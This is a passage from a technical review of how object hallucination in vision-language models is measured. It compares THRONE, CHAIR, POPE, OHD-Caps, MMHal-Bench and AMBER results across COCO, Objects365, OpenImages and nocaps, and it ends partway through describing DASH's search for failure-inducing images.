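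An encoder might make that guess because swans are often found on water, so Meehan and colleagues also gave the crop to the second encoder, which had not been trained on the image. If both encoders pointed to the right object, the likely explanation was a general association. If only the first did, they attributed the difference to memory of that image. They found such memorization with several training methods, even when the training data was about half of ImageNet, and longer training made it worse.

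The hidden object and visible background closely resemble POPEv2's covered laptop. Similar memory in a vision-language model's encoder could explain why LLaVA-1.5 did worse on patched images from the training set. But the encoders in this study produced no text, so nobody has shown that such memory affects a model's answers.

Jayaraman and colleagues extended the method in 2024 to CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. As *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes it, they used a training caption to retrieve other images and checked whether these contained objects from the original photograph, including objects the caption didn't mention. As before, the baseline was a second model that hadn't been trained on that photograph and caption. The model trained on them recovered more of the objects. *Captured by Captions* (2025), which proposes a different measure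 of memorization in CLIP, points out that this method has to separate memorization from spurious correlation and doesn't explain why a model memorizes some images and not others.

Part of the question can be tested without training two full vision-language models. Researchers could repeat the POPEv2 supplement's comparison without the patches, by asking ordinary POPE questions about equal numbers of images from COCO's 2017 training and validation sets. They would need several thousand images and a model whose developers have published exactly which images they trained it on. With only POPE's 1,500 questions about absent objects, a measured hallucination rate of 30% has a margin of error of more than two percentage points either way.

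## What happens to hallucination rates on Objects365

Two studies have each run a free-description test on both COCO and Objects365, and both measured much more hallucination on Objects365. Kaul and colleagues used their own test, THRONE, and found that about 30% of the objects models mentioned were hallucinated on COCO, against 50% on Objects365. Chen and colleagues used CHAIR on a partly newer set of models and found averages of 21% and 39%. The argument against COCO predicts a rise like this. But their results differ on whether the models that do well on COCO also do well on Objects365, and that difference gives some clues about the cause.

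### The dataset

Researchers at Megvii, a Chinese AI company, built Objects365 to train object detectors, programs that find objects in a picture and draw boxes around them. *Objects365* (Shao et al., 2019) describes 365 categories and more than 10 million boxes over about 600,000 training images. That is 16 or 17 boxes per image, roughly twice COCO's 7.7 objects. Ultralytics' documentation page, *Objects365 Dataset*, describes a larger release with 1,742,289 training images and 80,000 validation images. Its example categories are people, cars, chairs, bottles, dogs and street lights, all of which except street lights are also in COCO.

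Newer models may have been trained on Objects365, partly because it is good training data. Shao and colleagues found that a detector pretrained on Objects365 scored 42 on COCO's detection benchmark, while a comparison model trained on COCO for six times as long scored 39.3.

Kaul and colleagues chose Objects365 partly because its labels are meant to be exhaustive, with at least one box for every category that appears in an image. They could cite an estimate of how complete COCO's labels are, but for Objects365 they state only this goal. Any missing labels would raise the measured hallucination rate.

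### How THRONE scores a description

Kaul and colleagues give every model the same instruction to describe the image in detail. They then give only the description to three FLAN-T5 language models, with 250 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters. For each category on the object list, they ask each language model three questions: whether the image contains such an object, whether the text implies that it does, and whether the text explicitly mentions one.

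This produces nine yes/no answers per category. A category counts as mentioned if all nine are "yes" and as not mentioned if all nine are "no". If the answers are split, the category is left out of the scoring for that description. On COCO, split votes removed between 2.4% and 3.6% of the decisions for nine of the ten models with published figures, and 8.5% for the tenth, Otter-Image. The procedure requires 400,000 decisions per model for 5,000 COCO images, and nearly 1.9 million for 5,110 Objects365 images.

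Language models can handle wording that CHAIR's word matching misreads. One model described a fruit display as attractive to customers and shoppers, though nobody was in the picture. CHAIR counted a hallucinated person, while the language models correctly classified the sentence as not placing anyone in the scene. Kaul and colleagues checked 165 descriptions of COCO images by hand and estimated that THRONE misjudged 4.3% of objects and CHAIR 8.8%. Many of THRONE's errors came from category definitions. For example, COCO's "tv" category includes computer monitors, but a language model given a description that mentions a monitor will usually answer that there is no TV. Kaul and colleagues report no such check on Objects365, where 365 definitions leave more room for such mismatches.

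The final step compares the mentioned categories with the image's labels. Precision is the share of mentioned categories that appear in the labels, or 100% minus the measured hallucination rate, and recall is the share of labelled categories that the description mentions. Overall precision pools all the mentions, while class-wise precision averages the precision of each category. Suppose a model mentions a person in 90 descriptions, always correctly, and a toaster in 10, correctly in 2. Its overall precision is 92/100, or 92%, but its class-wise precision is (100% + 20%)/2, or 60%.

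To rank models, Kaul and colleagues combine class-wise precision and recall into a score called F0.5, which gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

### THRONE's results on the two sources

The 11 models in the comparison date from 2023 and early 2024, and each uses a language model of about 7 billion parameters. The table gives class-wise percentages:

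| Model | Precision, COCO | Precision, Objects365 | Recall, COCO | Recall, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Mistral | 84.4 | 57.8 | 64.2 | 35.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 79.9 | 49.9 | 61.8 | 31.9 |
| LLaVA-1.3 | 79.9 | 52.6 | 65.3 | 30.5 |
| LRV-Instruction-v2 | 78.4 | 51.4 | 58.8 | 26.6 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 77.6 | 51.3 | 67.0 | 34.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 77.2 | 53.7 | 71.9 | 33.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.9 | 53.9 | 56.4 | 34.3 |
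| Adapter-v2 | 68.2 | 48.9 | 70.6 | 28.5 |
| Adapter-v2.1 | 67.4 | 48.8 | 71.2 | 28.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 66.3 | 48.2 | 68.3 | 29.0 |
| Otter-Image | 25.2 | 9.5 | 16.9 | 4.4 |
| Mean | 70.4 | 47.8 | 61.1 | 28.9 |

Every model's precision falls, by between 16 and 30 points. Averaged over the models, the class-wise measured rate rises from about 30% to 52%.

Recall falls even further, to less than half its COCO level on average. A measured rate can rise without any increase in false mentions if the model makes fewer correct ones, as in InstructBLIP's overall scores. For every 100 labelled categories in the COCO images, the model correctly mentioned 74 and added about 31 that weren't in the labels. For every 100 in the Objects365 images, it correctly mentioned 37 and again added about 31. Its overall measured rate rose from 29% to about 46% because the correct mentions halved. An Objects365 picture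 has more labelled objects, so the number of false mentions per picture probably did rise, but the rate alone exaggerates how much the model's behaviour changed.

### How much overlap could explain

Training on the test images can't explain much of THRONE's gap, because the benchmark's COCO images come from the 2017 validation set. Kaul and colleagues also report that LLaVA's instruction data covers 81,479 images from COCO's training set. That is just under the 82,783 training images in the 2014 release, which suggests that LLaVA's developers used that release.

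Some test images could still have entered training through other datasets. But those images could explain the whole rise in the average overall rate, from 30% to 50%, only if they made up about two in five of the test images and the models made no false mentions on them. That is very unlikely, because LLaVA-1.5 is known to hallucinate objects even in pictures from its training data.

Familiarity with COCO images from training could still explain the drop in precision on Objects365, but LLaVA-1.5 provides weak evidence against this. Its training data adds several question sets based on COCO images to LLaVA's original data, so if familiarity with COCO were the main cause, LLaVA-1.5 should have lost more precision than LLaVA-1.3. Instead, its class-wise precision fell by 16 points, while LLaVA-1.3's fell by 27. The evidence is weak because the two models also differ in other ways.

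In THRONE, Kaul and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.900 between COCO and Objects365 and conclude that a COCO test is a good guide to how much a model hallucinates in general. That figure excludes one unnamed outlier, probably LLaVA-1.5, which moves from ninth place on COCO to second on Objects365 by class-wise F0.5. With all 11 models included, the correlation is about 0.70 for class-wise F0.5 and about 0.89 for overall precision, the closest counterpart to CHAIR's per-mention rate. THRONE therefore ranks these models in much the same order on both sources, although their scores on the two are very different.

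### CHAIR on both sources, with newer models

Chen and colleagues were studying programs that detect hallucinations from a model's internal signals, and measured hallucination rates as a by-product. They asked six models to describe 5,000 images from COCO's 2014 validation set and 5,000 from the Objects365 validation set, then labelled the objects in the descriptions with CHAIR. They counted each object only the first time it appeared in a description.

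The rates appear in their tables as the score of a detector that guesses at random. Such a detector flags real and hallucinated objects alike, so the share of its flags that are correct equals the share of objects that CHAIR marks as hallucinated. These are the measured rates per object mentioned:

| Model | COCO | Objects365 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 15.1% | 41.3% | 26.2 |
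| InternVL2-8B | 18.3% | 37.1% | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.8% | 43.7% | 22.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22.8% | 36.8% | 14.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.1% | 39.2% | 14.1 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2% | 34.4% | 8.2 |
| Mean | 21.4% | 38.8% | 17.4 |

Overlap with the test images is a more serious possibility here than in THRONE, because most of the 2014 validation images are in the 2017 training set.

Two models appear in both studies, which allows a rough check on whether training on the test images lowered the COCO rates. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate per mention rises from 31.9% on COCO to 46.0% on Objects365 under THRONE and from 25.1% to 39.2% under CHAIR, or 14.1 points each time. InstructBLIP's rises by 16.3 points under THRONE and 8.2 under CHAIR. If training on the test images had lowered the COCO rates much, the rises should be larger in the CHAIR study, where the COCO images are more likely to have been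 in the training data, but neither model's rise is larger there. However, the two tests score objects differently, and if LLaVA's developers used only the 2014 training images, neither set of COCO test images was in that part of its training data.

More surprisingly, the order of the models changes. Gemma-4 has the lowest hallucination rate on COCO but the second highest on Objects365, while InstructBLIP goes from the highest to the lowest. The rank correlation between the two sources is about −0.6, whereas THRONE's was strongly positive.

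With only six models, a correlation of −0.6 or lower would turn up about one time in eight even if the two orders were unrelated. The COCO order also depends on the prompt. When Chen and colleagues asked for the most obvious objects first and background details afterwards, InstructBLIP's rate on COCO fell from 26.2% to 21.3%, which moved it from last place to third. With the COCO rates from this prompt, the correlation with the original Objects365 order is only −0.2. (LLaVA-1.5-7B's results for the new prompt are identical to its old ones, which may be a copying error.) Since "nearly reversed" describes only one prompt and six models, it is safer to say that the COCO order was no guide to the Objects365 order in this study.

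### Why the newer models lose more

THRONE's results roughly match what would happen if moving to Objects365 turned the same share of every model's correct mentions into errors. All the rates would rise, but the models would stay in the same order. In the CHAIR study, the order changes. The share of mentions counted as correct falls by about a tenth for InstructBLIP, from 73.8% to 65.6%, and by nearly a third for Gemma-4, from 84.9% to 58.7%. Whatever changed the order must have affected Gemma-4, Qwen3-VL and InternVL2 more than the three older models.

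Overlap between training data and COCO could explain why these three models have the largest rises. If newer models trained on more COCO material, their hallucination rates would be unusually low on COCO and rise more on other images, as these three models' rates do. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues don't report what the models trained on. These model families' exposure to Objects365 is also unsettled, but any training on its images should have made their rises smaller.

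The newer models may also write longer descriptions. Chen and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL's are the longest of the six. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng (2025) argues that the cause is models' greater reliance on the preceding text to keep a longer answer coherent and complete, rather than length itself. But this effect would also raise the rate on COCO.

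Length can explain the different rises only if it matters more on Objects365, which it might because the object list is longer. For example, a long description of a hotel may mention the flags above its entrance. CHAIR ignores the flags on COCO because they aren't on COCO's object list. On Objects365 it can score them, and it will mark them as hallucinated if the annotators left them out.

Two results suggest that description length is not the main reason. In THRONE, LRV-Instruction-v2's descriptions had a median length of 103 characters on COCO, compared with 524 for LLaVA-Mistral, yet both models lost about 27 points of class-wise precision on Objects365. Also, if longer descriptions caused the extra errors, those errors should appear late in the text. Chen and colleagues found that hallucinated objects came later than real ones on COCO, but this pattern was weaker on Objects365 for Qwen3-VL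 and InternVL2. Many of the objects marked as hallucinated were therefore mentioned early, where models tend to name the easiest things to see. Some of these may be real objects that lack a label.

The scoring could also be less accurate for some models than for others. Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, point out that CHAIR works only with a fixed set of COCO objects and their synonyms. Using it on Objects365 requires a new list that maps words to 365 categories, and Chen and colleagues don't explain in the paper how they made theirs. A list with few synonyms would miss many correct mentions, and one with loose synonyms could put a word in the wrong one of two similar categories, which would then count as a hallucination. These errors would be more common for newer models with a wider vocabulary.

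CHAIR's records of what is in each picture may also differ between the two datasets. On COCO, the standard version also uses people's captions, which keeps the measured rates lower. Objects365 has boxes for object detection but no captions. If the study used the standard version on COCO, part of the rise comes from losing the captions. The loss would raise measured rates most for models that mention more of the objects that annotators skip.

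Chen and colleagues checked their main COCO results for word-matching errors by having the language model Claude read the descriptions and remove matched words that didn't refer to an object in the picture, such as "phone" in "phone number". Claude removed 10% to 15% of the matches for Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4. If 15% of Gemma-4's matches on Objects365 were also not objects, and CHAIR had counted every one as a hallucination, the rate among the remaining matches would be (41.3 − 15)/85, or about 31%, which is still twice Gemma-4's uncorrected COCO rate. Noise at the level seen on COCO therefore can't explain Gemma-4's rise. However, a list of 365 categories probably contains more words with double meanings, and nobody has reported the same check on Objects365.

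THRONE's language models could score the descriptions these six models have already produced, using the same images and labels. If the six models' ranking still changed between COCO and Objects365, word matching would not be the reason. If the ranking no longer changed, the two studies would disagree because they scored the descriptions differently.

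## OpenImages and nocaps, where absence is only partly labelled

Objects365 was meant to have every category labelled in every image, so a missing label there is a mistake. For OpenImages, by design, people checked only a selection of categories in each image and recorded whether each was present or absent. OpenImages therefore has a large stock of verified absences, which COCO and Objects365 lack, but it also has far more gaps in its labels.

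### How OpenImages records presence and absence

Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018), in *The Open Images Dataset V4*, describe 9.2 million Flickr photographs and a list of 19,794 classes, which range from breeds of dog to "sunset" and "love". Nobody could check that many classes for every picture. For the validation and test images, a classifier proposed every class to which it gave a confidence above 0.5, and people then decided whether each one was really there. A class can therefore have one of three states:

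- Present: the classifier proposed it and people confirmed it.
- Absent: the classifier proposed it and people rejected it.
- Unknown: nobody checked.

On average, a validation or test image has 8.8 confirmed classes and 4.5 rejected ones, so more than 19,700 remain unknown. For 600 classes of objects with a clear outline, annotators also drew boxes around the confirmed objects.

Two experts looked at 100 random images and listed every unlabelled object from the 600 classes. The labels covered 43% of the objects, or 59% excluding those that were very small, mostly hidden or cut off. Kuznetsova and colleagues compare this with a recall of 83% for COCO, which they take from the COCO paper. The 83% figure is well below the 99% that Lin and colleagues derived from their number of workers. The two COCO figures may not measure the same thing, but the lower one suggests that COCO's labels could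 be less complete than CHAIR and POPE assume.

The missing labels in OpenImages are unlikely to be random. An object goes unlabelled if the classifier misses it, which probably happens most with small or partly hidden objects. Missing labels could therefore raise the measured hallucination rate most for models good enough to recognise these objects.

### One picture with people but no "person" label

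*nocaps* (Agrawal, Desai and colleagues, 2018), which introduces the captioning benchmark of that name, includes an OpenImages picture of a gondola on a canal, labelled "gondola", "tree" and "vehicle". A person describing the picture mentioned a man, a woman and a sailor, none of whom is in the labels.

Suppose a yes/no test treated every unlabelled category as absent, as POPE does. People are among the most common objects in OpenImages, so the popular procedure would probably ask, "Is there a person in the image?" The expected answer would be "no", and a model that correctly answered "yes" would be marked as hallucinating, even though the image shows three people. A question about a boat would have the same problem, since a gondola is a boat.

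When Kuznetsova and colleagues score image classifiers, they avoid this by ignoring predictions about classes that nobody checked. A yes/no test could likewise ask only about confirmed and rejected classes. For the gondola picture, it could ask about the gondola, the tree and anything the annotators had rejected, but not about people. The validation images alone have plenty of rejected labels for such a test, with 185,618 compared with 1,500 questions about absent objects in each variant of POPE. However, some of the rejected labels name scenes, events or materials rather than objects.

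The results still wouldn't be comparable with POPE's. Every rejected class in the validation and test images is one that a classifier wrongly detected, and for that reason alone a model might wrongly answer "yes" to more questions about these classes than about POPE's random absent objects. OpenImages' training images include easier absences, because people also checked classes there that classifiers had rated unlikely. But a model is most likely to have trained on those images.

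### New pictures and new objects in nocaps

Agrawal and colleagues wanted to know whether captioning models could describe objects that COCO's captions rarely or never mention. They took 15,100 pictures from OpenImages' validation and test sets and collected eleven captions for each. They then matched COCO's 80 categories to OpenImages classes and added 39 others that COCO's captions mention more than 1,000 times, such as tables, plates and trees. These 119 classes count as familiar, and another 394 count as new. The benchmark divides its pictures accordingly:

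| Split | Labelled objects in the picture | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | Familiar ones only | 1,311 |
| Near-domain | Both familiar and new ones | 7,406 |
| Out-of-domain | New ones only | 1,883 |

nocaps is one of the few image sources that let researchers separate the effect of new pictures from the effect of new objects. Its in-domain split differs from COCO in pictures and labelling but has mostly the same kinds of object. The out-of-domain split contains different objects but shares the in-domain split's source and labelling method. If a model's hallucination rate rose mainly between the in-domain and out-of-domain splits, unfamiliar objects would be the likely cause.

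The separation isn't perfect, because the splits depend on OpenImages' incomplete labels. One of the paper's out-of-domain examples shows an army tank at a petrol station, and one of its human captions also mentions a truck, which is a COCO category. Images in nocaps also contain more categories than COCO's, with an average of 4.0 compared with 2.9. Agrawal and colleagues left out every image with only one labelled category, and such images make up a fifth of COCO.

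The captions can fill some of the gaps in the labels, as they do when CHAIR runs on COCO. The people in the gondola are an example. But the captions aren't independent of the labels, because Agrawal and colleagues showed the caption writers the labelled classes as optional keywords after someone in a pilot study called a red panda "a brown rodent".

Their experiments also show what can happen when an image contains an object that a model hasn't learned to name. A captioning system trained only on COCO described a man with a shotgun as holding a baseball bat, and a dolphin's fin as a bird. Baseball bats and birds are both COCO categories. Both captions contain hallucinated objects because the system had never learned to describe guns or dolphins, so they don't show that its scores on COCO were too good.

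### Captioning models from 2022

*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applied CHAIR on COCO and nocaps to captioning models whose final training stage used COCO captions. These models predate today's vision-language models and write short captions. The paper gives nocaps hallucination rates only for the out-of-domain split, so its results don't separate the effect of new images from that of new objects.

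They used OpenImages' class hierarchy to reduce its 600 object classes to 139 broader categories, keeping classes that have subclasses and those that stand alone. This prevents a caption from being marked wrong for using a general word where the label is specific. It may also hide some errors, because a model that confuses two subclasses of the same category can still count as correct.

| Model | Per mention, COCO | Per mention, nocaps | Per caption, COCO | Per caption, nocaps |
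|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinVL Base | 5.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 21.2% |
| VinVL Base, CIDEr-optimised | 5.7% | 17.4% | 10.9% | 32.1% |
| BLIP Base | 4.9% | 6.6% | 8.9% | 10.5% |
| BLIP Large | 4.7% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 10.5% |
| OFA Large | 4.7% | 6.4% | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| OFA Large, CIDEr-optimised | 4.2% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 12.4% |

All six models hallucinate more on nocaps, but BLIP's per-mention rate rises by only 1.7 points. In Chen and colleagues' CHAIR results on Objects365, the average rise is 17.4 points. Short captions probably help keep BLIP's increase small, since they tend to mention prominent objects, which are the most likely to have a label.

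CIDEr optimisation is an extra round of training that rewards a model when its captions resemble human ones. It made OFA hallucinate slightly less on COCO but more on nocaps, and it made VinVL hallucinate slightly more on COCO and much more on nocaps. So the gap between a model's COCO and nocaps rates can widen because the model gets worse on nocaps, even when its COCO rate hardly changes.

A second experiment makes the same point more strongly. Dai and colleagues connected CLIP's image encoder to a text generator and trained the combination on COCO captions, with or without an earlier round of training on other captions. The per-mention rates were:

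| Training before COCO | COCO | nocaps, out-of-domain | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 24.2% | 17.8 |
| Visual Genome captions | 5.5% | 9.0% | 3.5 |
| 3 million captioned web images | 6.0% | 8.3% | 2.3 |

The first and last models had the same COCO training, and their COCO scores differ by only 0.4 points. According to the argument against COCO, the first model's score would be inflated by 17.8 points and the last one's by 2.3, which is hard to reconcile with such similar scores. CHAIR scored both models against the same labels and object list, so the labels can't explain the difference either. A better explanation is that the web captions taught the last model to describe things that COCO's captions leave out.

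Overlap between the web images and nocaps could have helped the last model, but this is less likely because OpenImages' developers removed photographs that they found elsewhere on the internet. The Visual Genome result is harder to interpret because some of that dataset's pictures come from COCO, and because training on its short captions made the model name fewer objects per caption.

### Choosing the true caption among 28

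OHD-Caps tests the image encoder separately from the rest of a vision-language model. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, took 500 images each from COCO, Flickr30K and the out-of-domain part of nocaps. For each image, CLIP or a similar model must score the correct caption above 27 false ones, which random guessing would achieve 3.6% of the time.

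GPT-4 wrote the false captions by editing the correct one. Liu and colleagues picked three random, three popular and three adversarial absent objects, much as POPE does. Each group of three has seven possible combinations of one, two or three objects, and adding each combination to the correct caption gives 21 false captions. The other six leave out one or two objects that are in the picture.

Some of these captions aren't clearly false. Taking the person out of "A person on a snowboard weaves down a mountain slope" leaves a snowboard gliding down a slope, which is incomplete rather than hallucinated. The objects treated as absent also haven't been verified as absent, because the program SEEM labelled what each image contains. One supposedly false caption adds only the sky to a scene of a barber working beside a street.

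The table shows how often each model ranked the correct caption first:

| Model | COCO | Flickr30K | nocaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 15.2% | 17.6% | 10.2% |
| NegCLIP | 32.8% | 28.0% | 25.0% |
| CECLIP | 52.8% | 40.8% | 23.4% |
| BLIP2 | 62.6% | 42.2% | 41.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, retrained by Liu and colleagues | 80.4% | 85.0% | 82.0% |

NegCLIP and CECLIP are CLIP models trained further on COCO images and altered captions. CECLIP scored 37.6 points higher than the original CLIP on COCO but only 13.2 points higher on nocaps. This is some of the better evidence for premise 2, because it shows how scores changed with COCO training instead of only comparing two image sources. Liu and colleagues suspect that CECLIP partly memorized the correct captions. However, NegCLIP gained almost as much on nocaps (14.8 points) as on COCO (17.6), so COCO training doesn't always produce a large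 COCO advantage. The test also measures how well a model matches captions to images, and a vision-language model could behave differently when it writes captions.

Liu and colleagues retrained their model on false captions of the same kind, using 8,000 images each from COCO and Flickr30K. The retrained model did about as well on nocaps as on COCO. It may have become better at recognising objects in general, or it may have learned to distinguish captions written by people from captions edited by GPT-4, which would work equally well on any image.

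They also extended POPE to Flickr30K and nocaps and tested LLaVA-1.5, first with its usual encoder and then with a retrained one. Their published recall and share of "yes" answers imply that the model said "yes" to these shares of absent objects:

| Image source | Usual encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 21% | 9% |
| Flickr30K | 49% | 26% |
| nocaps | 39% | 21% |

Flickr30K has the highest rate, whereas nocaps should have it if unfamiliar objects were the main problem. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they labelled the added images. If they used SEEM again, the labels alone might explain much of the rise, since SEEM's labels also raised InstructBLIP's rate on COCO. The retrained encoder lowered the rates on all three sources, but the model also missed more objects that were present. On nocaps, recall fell from 92.7% to 84.0%.

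### MMHal-Bench and its grader

MMHal-Bench consists of 96 open-ended questions, each about a different OpenImages picture. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* introduced it partly because a model's yes/no answers don't always match its own detailed descriptions. The benchmark has twelve questions of each of eight types, including counting, comparison, attributes such as colour, and relations between objects, so the overall score reflects many errors that aren't object hallucinations. According to *RLHF-V*, the questions cover twelve groups of common objects from COCO, so the benchmark tests familiar kinds of object in new pictures.

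*Capturing Gaze Shifts for Guidance* (Qi, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the question asks about the person playing tennis, but the picture shows a racket and a ball on the ground and no people. The quoted answer describes a player in a white shirt and black shorts. HaloQuest, another benchmark that uses OpenImages photographs, along with generated images, puts more emphasis on such questions. Some of its questions assume something false about the picture, some ask for information that the picture doesn't contain, and others have answers that are hard to see. A model can fail by accepting a false assumption or by guessing when it should say that it can't tell, so a high error rate on HaloQuest doesn't necessarily mean that the model often hallucinates objects.

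A language model grades MMHal-Bench responses without seeing the image. According to *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026), the grader receives a list of the image's contents, the question, a human answer and the tested model's response, then gives a score from 0 to 6. A score below 3 counts as a hallucination. If the response mentions an object that is in the image but missing from both the list and the human answer, the grader cannot confirm it. The benchmark can therefore have the same missing-label problem as CHAIR, although the grader may be more lenient than a word-matching program.

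The original grader, a 2023 version of GPT-4, is no longer available. *SHIELD* (2025) used a later version and graded LLaVA-1.5 again for comparison. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and averaged five gradings, because its scores vary from one run to the next. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* used the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and scored a response 0 whenever the grader's output contained no valid rating, so a formatting error by the grader counts as a hallucination by the model. Scores from different papers may therefore differ even for identical responses.

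With only 96 questions, chance also matters a great deal. If a model hallucinates in half its responses, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 96) = 0.10, or ±10 percentage points

The margin of error for a single question type, with twelve questions, is about ±28 points. Averaging several gradings reduces the noise from the grader but not this error, which comes from the choice of questions. The difference between two models that answer the same questions can be more precise than these margins suggest, but a small difference still depends on very few answers. For example, Qi and colleagues' method for reducing hallucination lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's rate from 28.3% to 26.4%, a difference of about two questions.

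MMHal-Bench can still distinguish models that are far apart. Without that method, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 65.2% of its responses and Qwen3-VL-8B in 28.3%. On COCO, their CHAIR scores were almost level, with hallucinated objects in 50.2% and 51.4% of their captions. Qi and colleagues suggest that CHAIR's word matching penalises Qwen3-VL for its detailed descriptions. These results can't show how either model's rate changes outside COCO, because MMHal-Bench has no COCO version and its developers chose questions intended to make models fail.

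## Photographs newly collected from the web

Objects365 and OpenImages are public collections that developers can train on. Some researchers have instead assembled fresh sets of pictures and describe them as new, which can mean different things:

- Newly taken: the photograph is more recent than the model's training data.
- Newly collected: no earlier benchmark used the photograph.
- Never used in training: the tested model hasn't seen it.

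Premise 3 requires pictures that the model never saw in training. A photograph taken after the model was trained is certain to meet this requirement, but one newly collected from the web may have been online for a decade and already used in training. Once a benchmark is public, developers can also train later models on its pictures.

AMBER and DASH are the two main benchmarks that use newly collected photographs. Generated images are new to any model that predates them, but they have other problems.

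### AMBER's pictures and labels

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) say that the 1,004 images in *AMBER* have not been used to train vision-language models. Some come from Unsplash, a site of free-to-use photographs, and the rest from COCO's 2014 test set. Wang and colleagues reason that developers don't train on the test set because its labels are unpublished.

That makes labelled-image overlap unlikely, at least for models from 2023, but unlabelled-image overlap through a web crawl is still possible. Any model trained on COCO's training set also has same-dataset overlap with part of AMBER.

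AMBER's pictures are easier than COCO's in some ways. Wang and colleagues picked clear images with well-defined objects and discarded those that were too hard to label fully. Annotators then recorded every visible object, including background such as carpets and floors. Their labels cover 337 kinds of object, more than four times as many as COCO's. For each picture, annotators also listed absent objects that a model might hallucinate, so AMBER includes objects that people have confirmed are not there.

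In the free-description test, models receive the prompt "Describe this image." A program extracts the nouns from each description, keeps those on the object list and checks them against the picture's labels. LLaVA-1.5's measured hallucination rate per mention was 7.8%. Rates across the nine models ranged from 4.6% for GPT-4V to 21.6% for mPLUG-Owl.

### The same models on COCO and AMBER

A rate of 7.8% is hard to interpret without a COCO result obtained in a similar way. Wang and Lai (2026) provide one in *CLOSE*, which tests a method for removing hallucinated objects from descriptions. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on 500 COCO images and all of AMBER, with the same limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each benchmark's official prompt. The table shows the results without their method. The figures per description and per distinct object are calculated from their published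 counts.

| | LLaVA-1.5, COCO | LLaVA-1.5, AMBER | Qwen3-VL, COCO | Qwen3-VL, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rate per mention | 14.0% | 7.7% | 9.5% | 7.6% |
| Rate per distinct object | 25.9% | 13.0% | 26.6% | 16.4% |
| Correct objects per description | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| Hallucinated objects per description | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.03 |
| Descriptions with a hallucination | 50.0% | 36.0% | 57.8% | 60.1% |
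| Average length in tokens | 118 | 97 | 402 | 296 |

The published hallucination rates aren't quite comparable, because COCO's CHAIR pools all mentions while AMBER averages the rates of individual descriptions. The rate per distinct object is a fairer comparison because, on both benchmarks, it counts each object once per description and pools the results. It is 13 points lower on AMBER than on COCO for LLaVA-1.5 and 10 points lower for Qwen3-VL.

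LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated 42% fewer objects on AMBER. Its descriptions were also 17% shorter, but that probably explains only part of the drop.

Qwen3-VL, by contrast, hallucinated slightly more objects per description on AMBER, and slightly more of its descriptions contained a hallucination. Its hallucination rate still fell because the number of correct objects it mentioned more than doubled. AMBER's list includes many objects that COCO's lacks, and mentioning them lowers the rate when the annotators have labelled them. A longer object list can therefore lower or raise the measured rate.

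Some of Qwen3-VL's COCO hallucinations are also scoring errors. Wang and Lai found that 127 of the 440 came from words such as "seated", which CHAIR counted as an object, or from phrases such as "no dog". Without them, Qwen3-VL's rate per distinct object on COCO would be 20.5%, only four points above its rate on AMBER. AMBER's program makes similar mistakes, such as counting the "water" in "water bottle", so correcting only the COCO errors may make the gap look too small.

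Because the pictures, object list and scoring all change together, a higher hallucination rate on new images doesn't show that COCO scores are inflated, just as a lower rate on AMBER doesn't show that COCO makes models look worse than they are. The lower rate also doesn't rule out an effect from training on COCO, because AMBER's clear pictures could reduce hallucination by more than that training does on COCO images.

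Researchers could make a better comparison by scoring the benchmark's COCO and Unsplash pictures separately, with the same annotators, object list and prompt for both. If models trained on COCO did better on the COCO pictures than on equally difficult Unsplash ones, that training would be a plausible reason.

### Questions that all have the answer "no"

AMBER's yes/no test has 4,924 questions about whether an object is in the picture. The object is always absent, so the share of "yes" answers directly measures object hallucination. Wang and colleagues reported shares of 95.6% for the original LLaVA, 28.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 19.8% for InstructBLIP and 10.4% for GPT-4V.

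The correct answer to these AMBER questions is always "no", so a model that always says "no" gets a perfect score. POPE's F1 has the opposite bias, towards models that say "yes". AMBER's F1 for these questions adds no information. Its precision is calculated over the "no" answers, which are all correct, so F1 depends only on how often the model says "no".

AMBER's other questions, about attributes and relations, include some whose answer is "yes", so they can show whether a model has simply become more likely to answer "no". *ODE* fine-tuned LLaVA on generated pictures that had made it hallucinate, then tested it on AMBER. The share of absent objects that LLaVA correctly denied rose from 71.0% to 96.0%, but a greater tendency to answer "no" could also produce such a rise.

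On the attribute questions, the share of false claims that the model rejected rose from 50.7% to 90.7%, but F1 rose only from 64.8% to 68.0%. These figures imply that precision fell from about 90% to 54%, so almost half of the model's "no" answers to attribute questions were now wrong. Much of the improvement on absent objects may therefore come from the model answering "no" more often in general.

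### How DASH finds pictures that make a model fail

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, in *DASH* (2025), set out to find pictures in which a model repeatedly reports an object that isn't there. They searched ReLAION-5B, an index of several billion images from the web, for failures involving 380 objects. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model writes 50 short descriptions of scenes that often go with the object but don't contain it. For a hummingbird, these might be a bird feeder or a garden of red flowers.
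2. An image generator turns each description into a picture. The program then adjusts the generator's inputs over 25 rounds to make the tested model more likely to say "yes" while an object detector still finds no such object.
3. The program uses both the descriptions and the generated pictures as queries to find similar real photographs in the index.
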